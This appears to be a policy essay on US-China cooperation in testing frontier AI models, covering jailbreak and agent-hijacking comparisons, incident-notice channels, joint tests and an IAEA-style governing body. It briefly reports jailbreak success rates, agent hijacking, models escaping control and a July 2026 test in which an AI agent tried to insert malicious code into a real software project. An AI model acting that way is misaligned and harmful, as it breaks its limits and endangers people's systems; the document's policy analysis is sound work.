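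The capability gap was smaller, with the best American model solving over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model could match DeepSeek's performance at 35% lower cost on average, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

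Independent testing supports CAISI's finding about jailbreaks but makes the difference between Chinese and American models less clear. In January 2025 researchers from the American networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which failed to block any of them. But Meta's open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, failed on 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%, so weak safeguards were not limited to Chinese models. CAISI's comparison included an American open-weight model, which makes its result more convincing than if it had compared DeepSeek only with closed models.

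Eric Hartford, a developer who adapts open models, dismissed the CAISI report as political and pointed out that it had found no backdoor or spyware. This is a reasonable criticism of how the administration presented the report, but it doesn't address the report's figures on jailbreaks and hijacking.

DeepSeek had published its own safety results in *Nature* two weeks earlier. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and said the model was much safer with the filter DeepSeek recommends. CAISI's results are more relevant to a business that downloads the model and adds no filter, while DeepSeek's are more relevant to people who use a filtered service.

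The Chinese government has mostly objected to foreign governments' motives. When several countries restricted DeepSeek on official devices in early 2025, China's Foreign Ministry accused them of stretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology.

Later American reports have been more mixed. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI co-wrote the July report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which should make that report harder to dismiss as American propaganda. A Chinese institute might work with a center that sometimes reports favorable results for Chinese models. But the institute would have to assume that CAISI would use anything it learned from the partnership in its next report.

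### Export controls, copied outputs and the law

American export controls make every form of cooperation politically harder, and some forms legally harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The meeting still took place, but a Chinese institute that wanted to rent powerful computers abroad for a joint test might now be unable to do so. It would also be dealing with a center that is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the controls.

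American export controls generally do not cover published technology, so CAISI can discuss a public benchmark or model with Chinese testers far more easily than it can give them unpublished code.

American developers' complaints about copying are another obstacle. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can give a weaker developer some of a stronger one's abilities at low cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek.

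One of the Network's joint exercises had 130,800 samples in its cybersecurity part alone. A large test could therefore generate about as many outputs as Anthropic says DeepSeek took, though many would be short answers of little use for training. The concern is serious for closed models but doesn't apply to open-weight ones, which anyone can already query as often as they like.

Congress has also restricted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the offices that oversee CAISI. Since 2011, annual spending laws have included the Wolf Amendment, which bars the office and NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. Recent versions allow exceptions if the office consults the FBI, certifies that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or information, and notifies Congress 30 days in advance.

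The Wolf Amendment binds the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios heads. It does not name NIST or the Treasury, so CAISI staff can meet Chinese counterparts and Bessent can lead the dialogue. But if CAISI's leaders work for Kratsios and his office pays for a meeting with Chinese officials, the amendment could apply to that meeting.

Lawyers have disputed how far Congress can restrict talks with China. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on such talks. The Justice Department had already advised that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

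The clause covers only bilateral activity, so the science office can more easily meet Chinese officials in a larger group. According to Tanner and colleagues, one of the office's advisers spoke at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a forum for all 193 member states. A meeting of the whole Network with a Chinese observer would probably raise fewer legal questions for the office than a meeting with CAICT alone.

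The United States and China renewed their main scientific agreement in December 2024, but they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. A testing partnership would therefore need its own agreement.

Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, companies must report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. CAICT belongs to that ministry. The rules also restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If a joint hacking test turned up a new flaw in widely used software, Chinese testers might have to keep it from their foreign partners. Those partners would worry that the Chinese state would exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it.

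### Five forms of participation

| Form | What the sides would reveal | What they would gain | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That a model had caused harm or escaped control | Time to protect their own systems | Both governments, with reports from developers |
| Published methods | Little beyond what is public, plus the reasoning behind it | Results that others can interpret | The Treasury and CAISI; CAICT and its ministry |
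| Observer status | The Network's drafts and disagreements; China's views on them | Wider use of the Network's methods; standing and early knowledge for China | Probably all ten members, and Beijing |
| Joint tests on open-weight models | How each institute prompts, runs and grades a test | A check on their own results and on the other side's | The institutes taking part and their governments |
| Unreleased models | Capabilities, safeguards and weak points before launch | A warning while the developer can still act | Developers, the White House, the Commerce Department and Chinese ministries |

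### Warning each other of incidents

The incident channel might be used for accidents like UK AISI's in July 2026, when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. If the project had belonged to a Chinese company, Chinese officials could have mistaken the attempt for a British or American attack. A useful notice would describe what the agent did and when, which systems it had reached, whether it was still running, and how to recognize its activity. It would not have to include the model or the test.

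This form of participation largely avoids the legal obstacles. A notice gives the other side no chips and no model outputs to copy, and other Network members don't have to consent to a bilateral channel. Having the Treasury lead also helps, because the Wolf Amendment doesn't restrict that department.

The harder problem is getting either side to use the channel. A government that reports an accident admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and CAISI would have a strong reason to cite a Chinese admission in its next assessment of Chinese AI. Either side might also refuse to answer, as China's defense minister did when the US defense secretary tried to call him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

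Most of the channel's rules are still missing. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for a notice or what the notice would contain. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

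Chinese officials seem to have considered the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators on plans to use the November round to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

A sensible first version would cover only incidents that had reached, or might soon reach, systems in the other country. This would avoid a long argument about what counts as loss of control and spare both governments from reporting every embarrassing test at home. The channel will have failed if one side first learns about a serious incident from the news. CAISI and CAICT should each have someone on call who can read an AI agent's records, since finance officials probably can't. The two sides could also exchange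 practice messages every month, so that silence during a real incident would be informative.

### Exchanging published methods

Bessent has said that the United States expects to exchange testing practices, and CAICT has invited foreign organizations to pool theirs. NIST's drafts are open to public comment, so Chinese experts could respond to the draft on "uplift" by the February deadline without any new agreement. The exchange would be more useful if the people who run the tests met to explain their choices, such as how many attempts they allow and how they check an AI grader.

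The two sides would first have to find out whether they mean the same thing by "safety". One proposal in Yuyuan Tantian's account was therefore to discuss a common way of classifying AI risks, including which risks are "major" and what model behavior counts as a serious loss of control. Abiri suggests discussing next what developers must do before they release a system. The governments might agree on which risks to test for but not on what a developer must do after a bad result.

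Neither side would reveal much, so leakage and copying are minor worries. CAISI's competitive mandate is a bigger obstacle. Both countries want their own standards to prevail, so each may use the exchange to promote its methods.

The two sides could also exchange documents that no one uses. A good sign that the documents were being used would be a Chinese evaluation report that gives the number of attempts, the settings, the grader and the uncertainty, as the Network recommends, or an American report that uses a Chinese benchmark.

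### A seat as an observer

As an observer, China would attend some of the Network's meetings and perhaps comment on drafts, but would have no say in decisions. The Network has no published rule for admitting observers. If the members decided by consensus, any of the ten could block China's admission. Australia and Japan, which have had long disputes with Beijing, might well do so.

The largest obstacle is the American position. The US takes part in the Network partly to counter "authoritarian influence" and has rejected worldwide governance of AI. BigGo Finance reported that Trump told an audience in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, that he opposed strong regulations that would suppress the technology. An observer seat for China in a group that only gives advice would be compatible with that position, because such a group regulates nobody. But opponents in Congress could easily describe the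 seat as giving China a place in America's network.

China may not want the seat either. It now has WAICO, and it would gain little prestige from sitting silently in a group that Britain coordinates and the United States founded.

Testers from member countries such as Britain or Canada may also be less willing to admit that a method doesn't work when a Chinese official is present. The Network could avoid most of these problems by inviting Chinese researchers to particular technical sessions. This would also let it avoid deciding whether CnAISDA or CAICT represents China. The Network has already included industry participants in discussions about evaluation, so its meetings are not only for governments. A session on multilingual testing or on how to report uncertainty would reveal few secrets.

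### Joint tests on open-weight models

A joint test on open-weight models would give both sides the most useful knowledge at an acceptable risk. It could be modeled on the Network's own exercises. To make the test fair, it should include at least one Chinese model and one from elsewhere. The institutes should publish the results for both, regardless of the outcome.

Agent hijacking would be a good first subject. CAISI has reported a large difference between DeepSeek and American models, and CAICT could try to reproduce it. If CAICT got a similar result, Chinese developers would have a reason to act that did not come only from Washington. If the result was very different, the two institutes could compare transcripts to look for the cause, as the first three Network teams did with their math test. CAISI and CAICT should use invented software and websites so that the test doesn't uncover real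 flaws that Chinese rules might prevent CAICT from sharing.

The institutes would have to leave some subjects out. Beijing will not help measure whether models repeat its political narratives, and democratic governments will not help test whether models obey Chinese censorship. Tests for biological and chemical weapons are too likely to leak.

A Chinese partner and the foreign testers would still learn each other's methods for eliciting a model's abilities. These methods have some military value, since someone who can bring out a model's full hacking ability can also use it. But the Network has published a good deal of advice on elicitation, and the institutes could limit the exchange to those they had agreed on for the test.

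Singapore may be a better partner than CAISI for the first attempt. It has worked with BAAI, led the Network's language tests, and has no mandate to assess adversaries. It could run a small exercise with CAICT and invite other members to repeat the results. Network members usually opt in to exercises, so this would not need a vote on China's status, though Singapore would presumably ask Washington and London first. It would also have to check US export rules before sending anything unpublished to BAAI, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. CAISI could then analyze the published records, much as it contributed to the second exercise.

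Such a test fails if the partners suppress an unwelcome result, so they should agree in writing beforehand on the tasks, the grading and a publication date.

### Sharing unreleased models

All the obstacles apply when the model is unreleased. American developers would be showing their newest product to institutions that work closely with their Chinese rivals, and they accuse several of those rivals of copying. The Commerce Department would probably refuse, given its June order against foreign users of two Anthropic models. Even Britain's access depends on goodwill in the White House. According to AsiaOne, Bessent believes the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

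Chinese developers of closed models would have similar reasons to refuse. They would be giving early access to their models to a center that publishes their weaknesses and whose parent department limits their supply of chips. Chinese ministries would probably have to approve as well, and CnAISDA does not seem able to promise their consent.

Each side could instead run an agreed public test on its own unreleased models and tell the other the result. This would avoid handing over a model, but the other side couldn't check the result before release, and a government might want to hide a high score on a dangerous skill. The reports would still have some value, because the other side could repeat the test after release to see whether the earlier result was honest, and a few accurate reports would be a reason to trust the next one.

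Open-weight models are one plausible exception. A Chinese company that plans to publish a model's weights next week gives up little secrecy by letting a foreign institute test them this week. A leak could still spoil the launch, but rivals could copy the model after release anyway. The benefit is large because those few days are the last chance to fix a dangerous model before copies spread. Singapore could make the first request, through CAICT, to test one model from one developer. It could not offer early access to an American model in return, so the developer would have to value the advice enough to agree without it.

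## From a network of testers to a governing body

Even if all the cooperation described so far worked, the Network could not stop a developer from releasing a model that its members had found dangerous. Lehane implied something stronger when he compared the proposed body with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has a treaty, a budget its members must pay, inspectors and a way to refer cases to the UN Security Council, and the Network has none of these. The comparison works fairly well for setting standards but much less well for inspections, because an AI agency would mainly have to inspect companies in the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse. OpenAI has also changed the idea since May. By July it was describing an American-led framework built on democratic values, which the White House has not accepted either.

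### What the atomic energy agency can do

Seventy states signed the IAEA's statute in October 1956 after a conference of 82 states, according to Bechhoefer and Stein's *Atoms for Peace* (1957). The treaty took effect in July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Statute*. It needed 18 ratifications, including three from a list of five powers, so the agency could have started without the Soviet Union. The People's Republic of China joined only in 1984. An AI body could also start without China and admit it later, but China would be joining under rules it had not helped to write, and it now has WAICO as an alternative.

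Under the IAEA statute, later applicants for membership need a recommendation from the Board of Governors and then approval from the General Conference, a larger body in which every member has one vote. Both bodies must decide that the applicant is able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership. The Board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. A similar rule for AI would almost certainly give seats to both the United States and China.

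Members share the agency's administrative costs, including inspections, on a scale modeled on the UN's. A member that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. National institutes can't meet that standard, because their staff work for governments. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) covers CAISI's informal reporting to the White House, which would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

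In a story carried by Claims Journal, Bloomberg paraphrased Lehane as saying that the agency sets safety standards "to prevent weapons proliferation". Under the agency's statute, setting safety standards and preventing proliferation are separate jobs. Safety standards protect people from accidents and radiation. They apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it helps, and elsewhere only if a state asks, so for most nuclear plants they are advice, much like the Network's guidance on testing.

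Under its statute, the agency works to prevent proliferation through safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to military use. The agency can examine a reactor's design, require the operator to keep records of nuclear material, and send inspectors to compare those records with the material on site. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and to the people who handle the material. Officials of the host state may accompany inspectors but may not delay them.

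If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to fix the problem and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of any material or equipment that came with it. The agency can do little more. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

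These powers also begin with a state's consent. Under its statute, the agency applies safeguards to projects it helps and to activities that states ask it to check. Most inspections today stem from the separate Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. The nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes, including the United States and China, choose which of their facilities to open to inspection.

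| | IAEA | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty | A mission statement |
| Membership | Open to states that the existing members approve | Ten members, no published rule for admission |
| Money | Shares that members must pay | No common budget |
| Staff | International, barred from taking governments' instructions | Employees of national bodies |
| Standards | Binding where the agency helps or a state has agreed | Voluntary |
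| Access | Inspectors may enter safeguarded sites | Whatever a developer allows |
| After a bad result | Report to the Security Council, loss of the agency's help | Nothing that members have agreed on |

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The Network already resembles the IAEA's technical side. It has expert staff, has begun to write shared standards, and has experience checking teams' results against each other. Rivals can belong to the same technical body, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the IAEA while they built up their arsenals during the Cold War.

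The IAEA's original bargain may be the most useful part of the comparison. Countries that wanted nuclear technology for electricity or medicine could get materials, equipment and training through the agency if they promised not to use this help for military purposes and let inspectors check. Many governments now want access to frontier models about as much, so a body that could offer access could ask for commitments in return.

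The inspections are much harder to copy. Uranium and plutonium are physical, so an inspector can weigh them, and a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the records. A model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and an inspector who finds the original learns nothing about copies elsewhere. An inspector also can't tell how dangerous a model is without testing it, and the result depends heavily on how well the tester elicits the model's abilities.

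An AI agency could count computer chips instead, since training a frontier model takes large data centers that are hard to hide. This would help detect a secret training run, but it would reveal little about what the finished model could do or who was running a copy on much smaller machines.

Private companies also hold most of the evidence, such as training records, internal test results and logs of how people use a model. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) pointed out that outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centers where companies train models, and called enforcement the "open question". Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has compulsory powers, so a government that signed a treaty would have to pass a law before it could promise inspectors access to that evidence. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. IAEA inspectors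 see them too, and the agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose them.

The IAEA model fits AI worst in whom it inspects. It puts the heaviest duties on countries without nuclear weapons and mostly lets the strongest powers volunteer for inspection. An AI agency that did the same would inspect Kenya and Canada closely and leave the leading American and Chinese developers alone. To be useful, it would have to start with the strongest powers.

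A treaty would also be slow to change. Two-thirds of the IAEA's members must ratify any amendment to its statute, and by the end of 1989 they had amended it only three times. AI evaluations can become outdated within months, so an AI treaty should contain only the basic duties and leave the choice of tests and thresholds to technical staff.

### From a body with China to a democratic forum

Lehane's mention of China in May was unusual for OpenAI. In July 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI returned to this theme within weeks of the May briefing.

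The blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June was mostly about American institutions. It would make CAISI permanent, have its director report to a Cabinet member, give it access to classified computers and let it certify private assessors. CAISI's most urgent task would be to measure "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Foreign institutes appear near the end as a possible "foundation for coordinated action" if governments later need stronger safeguards. The blueprint keeps Lehane's idea of linking the institutes but leaves most of the network's authority for later.

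Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposed a slightly more definite role for the network. National institutions would agree on methods and "recognize trusted evidence" from one another, so a good test in one country could be accepted in another.

Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. According to Capacity, he asked for an international forum "for discussion" that would set testing standards, provide impartial analysis of risks and give nations a venue for cooperation. Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, reportedly called in a closed session for a US-led coalition to shape the rules.

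Lehane told reporters afterward that the leaders and executives had been "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He hoped common standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. Five days earlier, Washington had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models.

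An OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired. The board is a much more modest model than the IAEA, because it has no treaty or inspectors and relies on national authorities to carry out its recommendations. The Network could become a similar body without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

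Two weeks later Altman published a stronger version in the Financial Times. He now proposed that the forum be "US-led", and he dropped the phrase "for discussion". The forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", rather than serve as a venue for cooperation. It could also act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. Altman named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

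This is close to the IAEA's original bargain, but the reward for joining may be smaller than it seems. The United States already promotes American AI to partner countries through an export program, and anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Judging by CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a country outside the forum might lose less than a year of progress, along with some technical support. That loss could matter a great deal to a government defending its banks against the newest hacking tools, but not to one that wants an AI tutor for its schools.

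Altman's summary also leaves open who would decide whether a country had broken the rules. If Washington decided alone, the forum would be little more than American export policy with standards attached. An independent technical panel would be more credible, but the administration would have to accept its findings even against an ally or an American company.

By 15 July, Lehane was describing a sequence in which American states would align their laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would use that standard to build a global approach based on "democratic values". The post doesn't mention China. The audience probably explains some of the change, since Lehane's remark in May answered a question about a summit in Beijing, whereas the June and July documents were for American lawmakers and their allies. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Altman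 called for common standards and fast reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). China is a permanent member of the Council, so OpenAI may still hope to include it in some measures.

### Hassabis's standards body

The day before Lehane's post, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a body with more power over companies. It would be patterned on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier, then test those models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

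Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. OpenAI's blueprint would also require an evaluation, but would let the developer decide whether to release the model.

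ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubted that rivals such as China would heed an American standards body. But the plan doesn't entirely depend on China's cooperation, because it could cover frontier models from any country. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests. This requirement would be much harder to enforce against open-weight models, which Americans can download from abroad, and it would not affect what Chinese companies do at home.

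Hassabis's plan has a practical advantage as a starting point for an international body, because one country can set it up alone and others can copy it or accept its results. Its weakness is that other countries would be joining an American system after the Americans had designed it.

### What the White House has said

The administration had rejected global governance before Lehane spoke, and it has kept doing so. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI" and that AI governance "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did China.

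On 25 June, eight days after the G7 lunch, State Department official Jacob Helberg told a Washington meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described the speech as rejecting efforts to create a global framework.

The administration had already declined to join one body, and on 1 September it began to oppose the creation of new ones. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would urge G20 countries not to build new institutions for governing AI. Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the meeting where this campaign began. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so a plan to build a governing body around it would need his support while he was helping to campaign against new ones.

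Trump repeated the position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, when he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". He promised to encourage AI rather than restrain it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought this left the administration more or less alone. Leaders of about twenty countries had just called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Canada and Germany were among them, but the United States and China were not.

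The administration became more cooperative in the autumn. It agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, let American developers resume early sharing with UK AISI, and said it expected to exchange testing practices with Beijing. But none of these steps created an institution that could tell an American company what to do. On 19 November, after these steps, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

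The position has therefore not changed, though the administration interprets it to allow a fair amount of technical cooperation. Altman's forum might fit if it stayed American-led and gave nobody power over American companies, but it could then do little governing. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as open to international oversight within the UN framework. A body acceptable to China would therefore probably have to be close to the UN, and Washington objects most to bodies of that kind.

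### Whether the companies would write their own rules

The main criticism of these proposals is that the leading developers would shape the rules to suit themselves. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank that receives money from Google and Meta, calls the companies' G7 offer "obviously self-serving". The companies would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each country. A forum limited to technical standards could make governments appear to be in control while leaving the companies' market power and conduct unchanged. Kratsios made a related complaint in New Delhi that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents".

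Some details of the proposals support the charge. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the standards body's money, and wants it to develop its first tests in consultation with the companies it is testing. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. It makes sense for people who build frontier models to help with that work, but their involvement gives a developer early influence over the questions assessors will ask. Altman's forum could also bring OpenAI customers, because the reward for following the rules would be access to products like OpenAI's.

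The companies answer that they are asking governments to take power away from them. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and said technologists have no "special wisdom about humanity", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint would apply its strictest requirements only to the most capable systems, so that startups would not face the same costs. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and eventually have the body write secret tests without the companies' help.

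Part of this answer is convincing. A rule that stops every developer from cutting corners can be good both for the public and for a company that fears its rivals will cut them first. A requirement that applies only to the few most capable models does little to keep small competitors out. But Altman's appeal to democratic government is hard to reconcile with a blueprint in which the government tests a model and the company then does as it likes. Hassabis's plan is better on this point because a developer could fail the test.

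The larger worry is that a standards body funded mostly by developers may hesitate to fail their models. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting a compulsory fee and passing it on to the body, so that no company could withhold money after a bad result. Brookings recommends bringing governments and civil society into the process and making the outcome enforceable. Brookings's best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore the standards risk being blacklisted, which makes it harder for them to do business abroad.

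### What would have to be added, and in what order

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for reading like a list of obligations when it is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Turning the Network into a governing body would also involve steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, penalties would be unfair without reliable evidence, and nobody can gather that evidence without access to the models.

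Suppose that Singapore's institute suspects that an unreleased American model could help someone shut down a power grid. Today it could warn the developer and the other members, and hope that they listened. Five additions would change that:

1. A legal mandate. Members could sign a treaty, or each could pass a similar law requiring tests by agreed methods. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but in the United States it would normally need two-thirds of the Senate. Matching laws would be quicker, and a few members could start without the rest. Either would give Singapore's warning an official standing that it now lacks. This step will have failed if governments sign a declaration and then pass no laws.
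2. A secretariat. A small permanent staff would receive Singapore's warning, ask a second institute to repeat the test and keep the records. Members should pay for it in fixed shares, and its staff should be free of national instructions, as at the IAEA. Borrowing staff from the institutes would be cheaper, but an American on loan from CAISI might find it hard to press a case that the White House disliked. If the secretariat regularly waits for one capital's approval before it opens a case, it isn't independent.
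3. Rights of access. The second institute would need the model before release, with its safeguards off, and probably the developer's own test results as well. The law in the developer's home country would have to require this, so American consent is indispensable here. To limit the risk of theft, testers could work on the company's premises. A clear sign of failure would be testers having to wait until launch day and use the model like any other customer.
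4. A duty to report. Developers would have to report dangerous results and serious incidents, and institutes would have to pass them on. The IAEA's rules are a good guide, because neither an inspector nor the director general may keep a violation quiet. CAISI's halt to its public reports in June shows how easily officials can stop the flow of information when no such duty exists. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, which members would need before they could enforce the duty. They will know it isn't working if they keep learning about incidents from newspapers.
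5. Consequences. If both institutes found the model dangerous, the mildest response would be to publish a warning. Governments could also refuse to buy the model. OpenAI has already suggested that American agencies avoid frontier systems that have not had a recognized evaluation, and other members could adopt the same rule without a treaty. A ban on selling the model until the developer had fixed it would be much stronger. The route to the Security Council would add little in this case, because the United States could veto any action against an American company. Members should therefore agree in advance on what each will do in its own market. Otherwise, the developer could release the model anyway and lose nothing.
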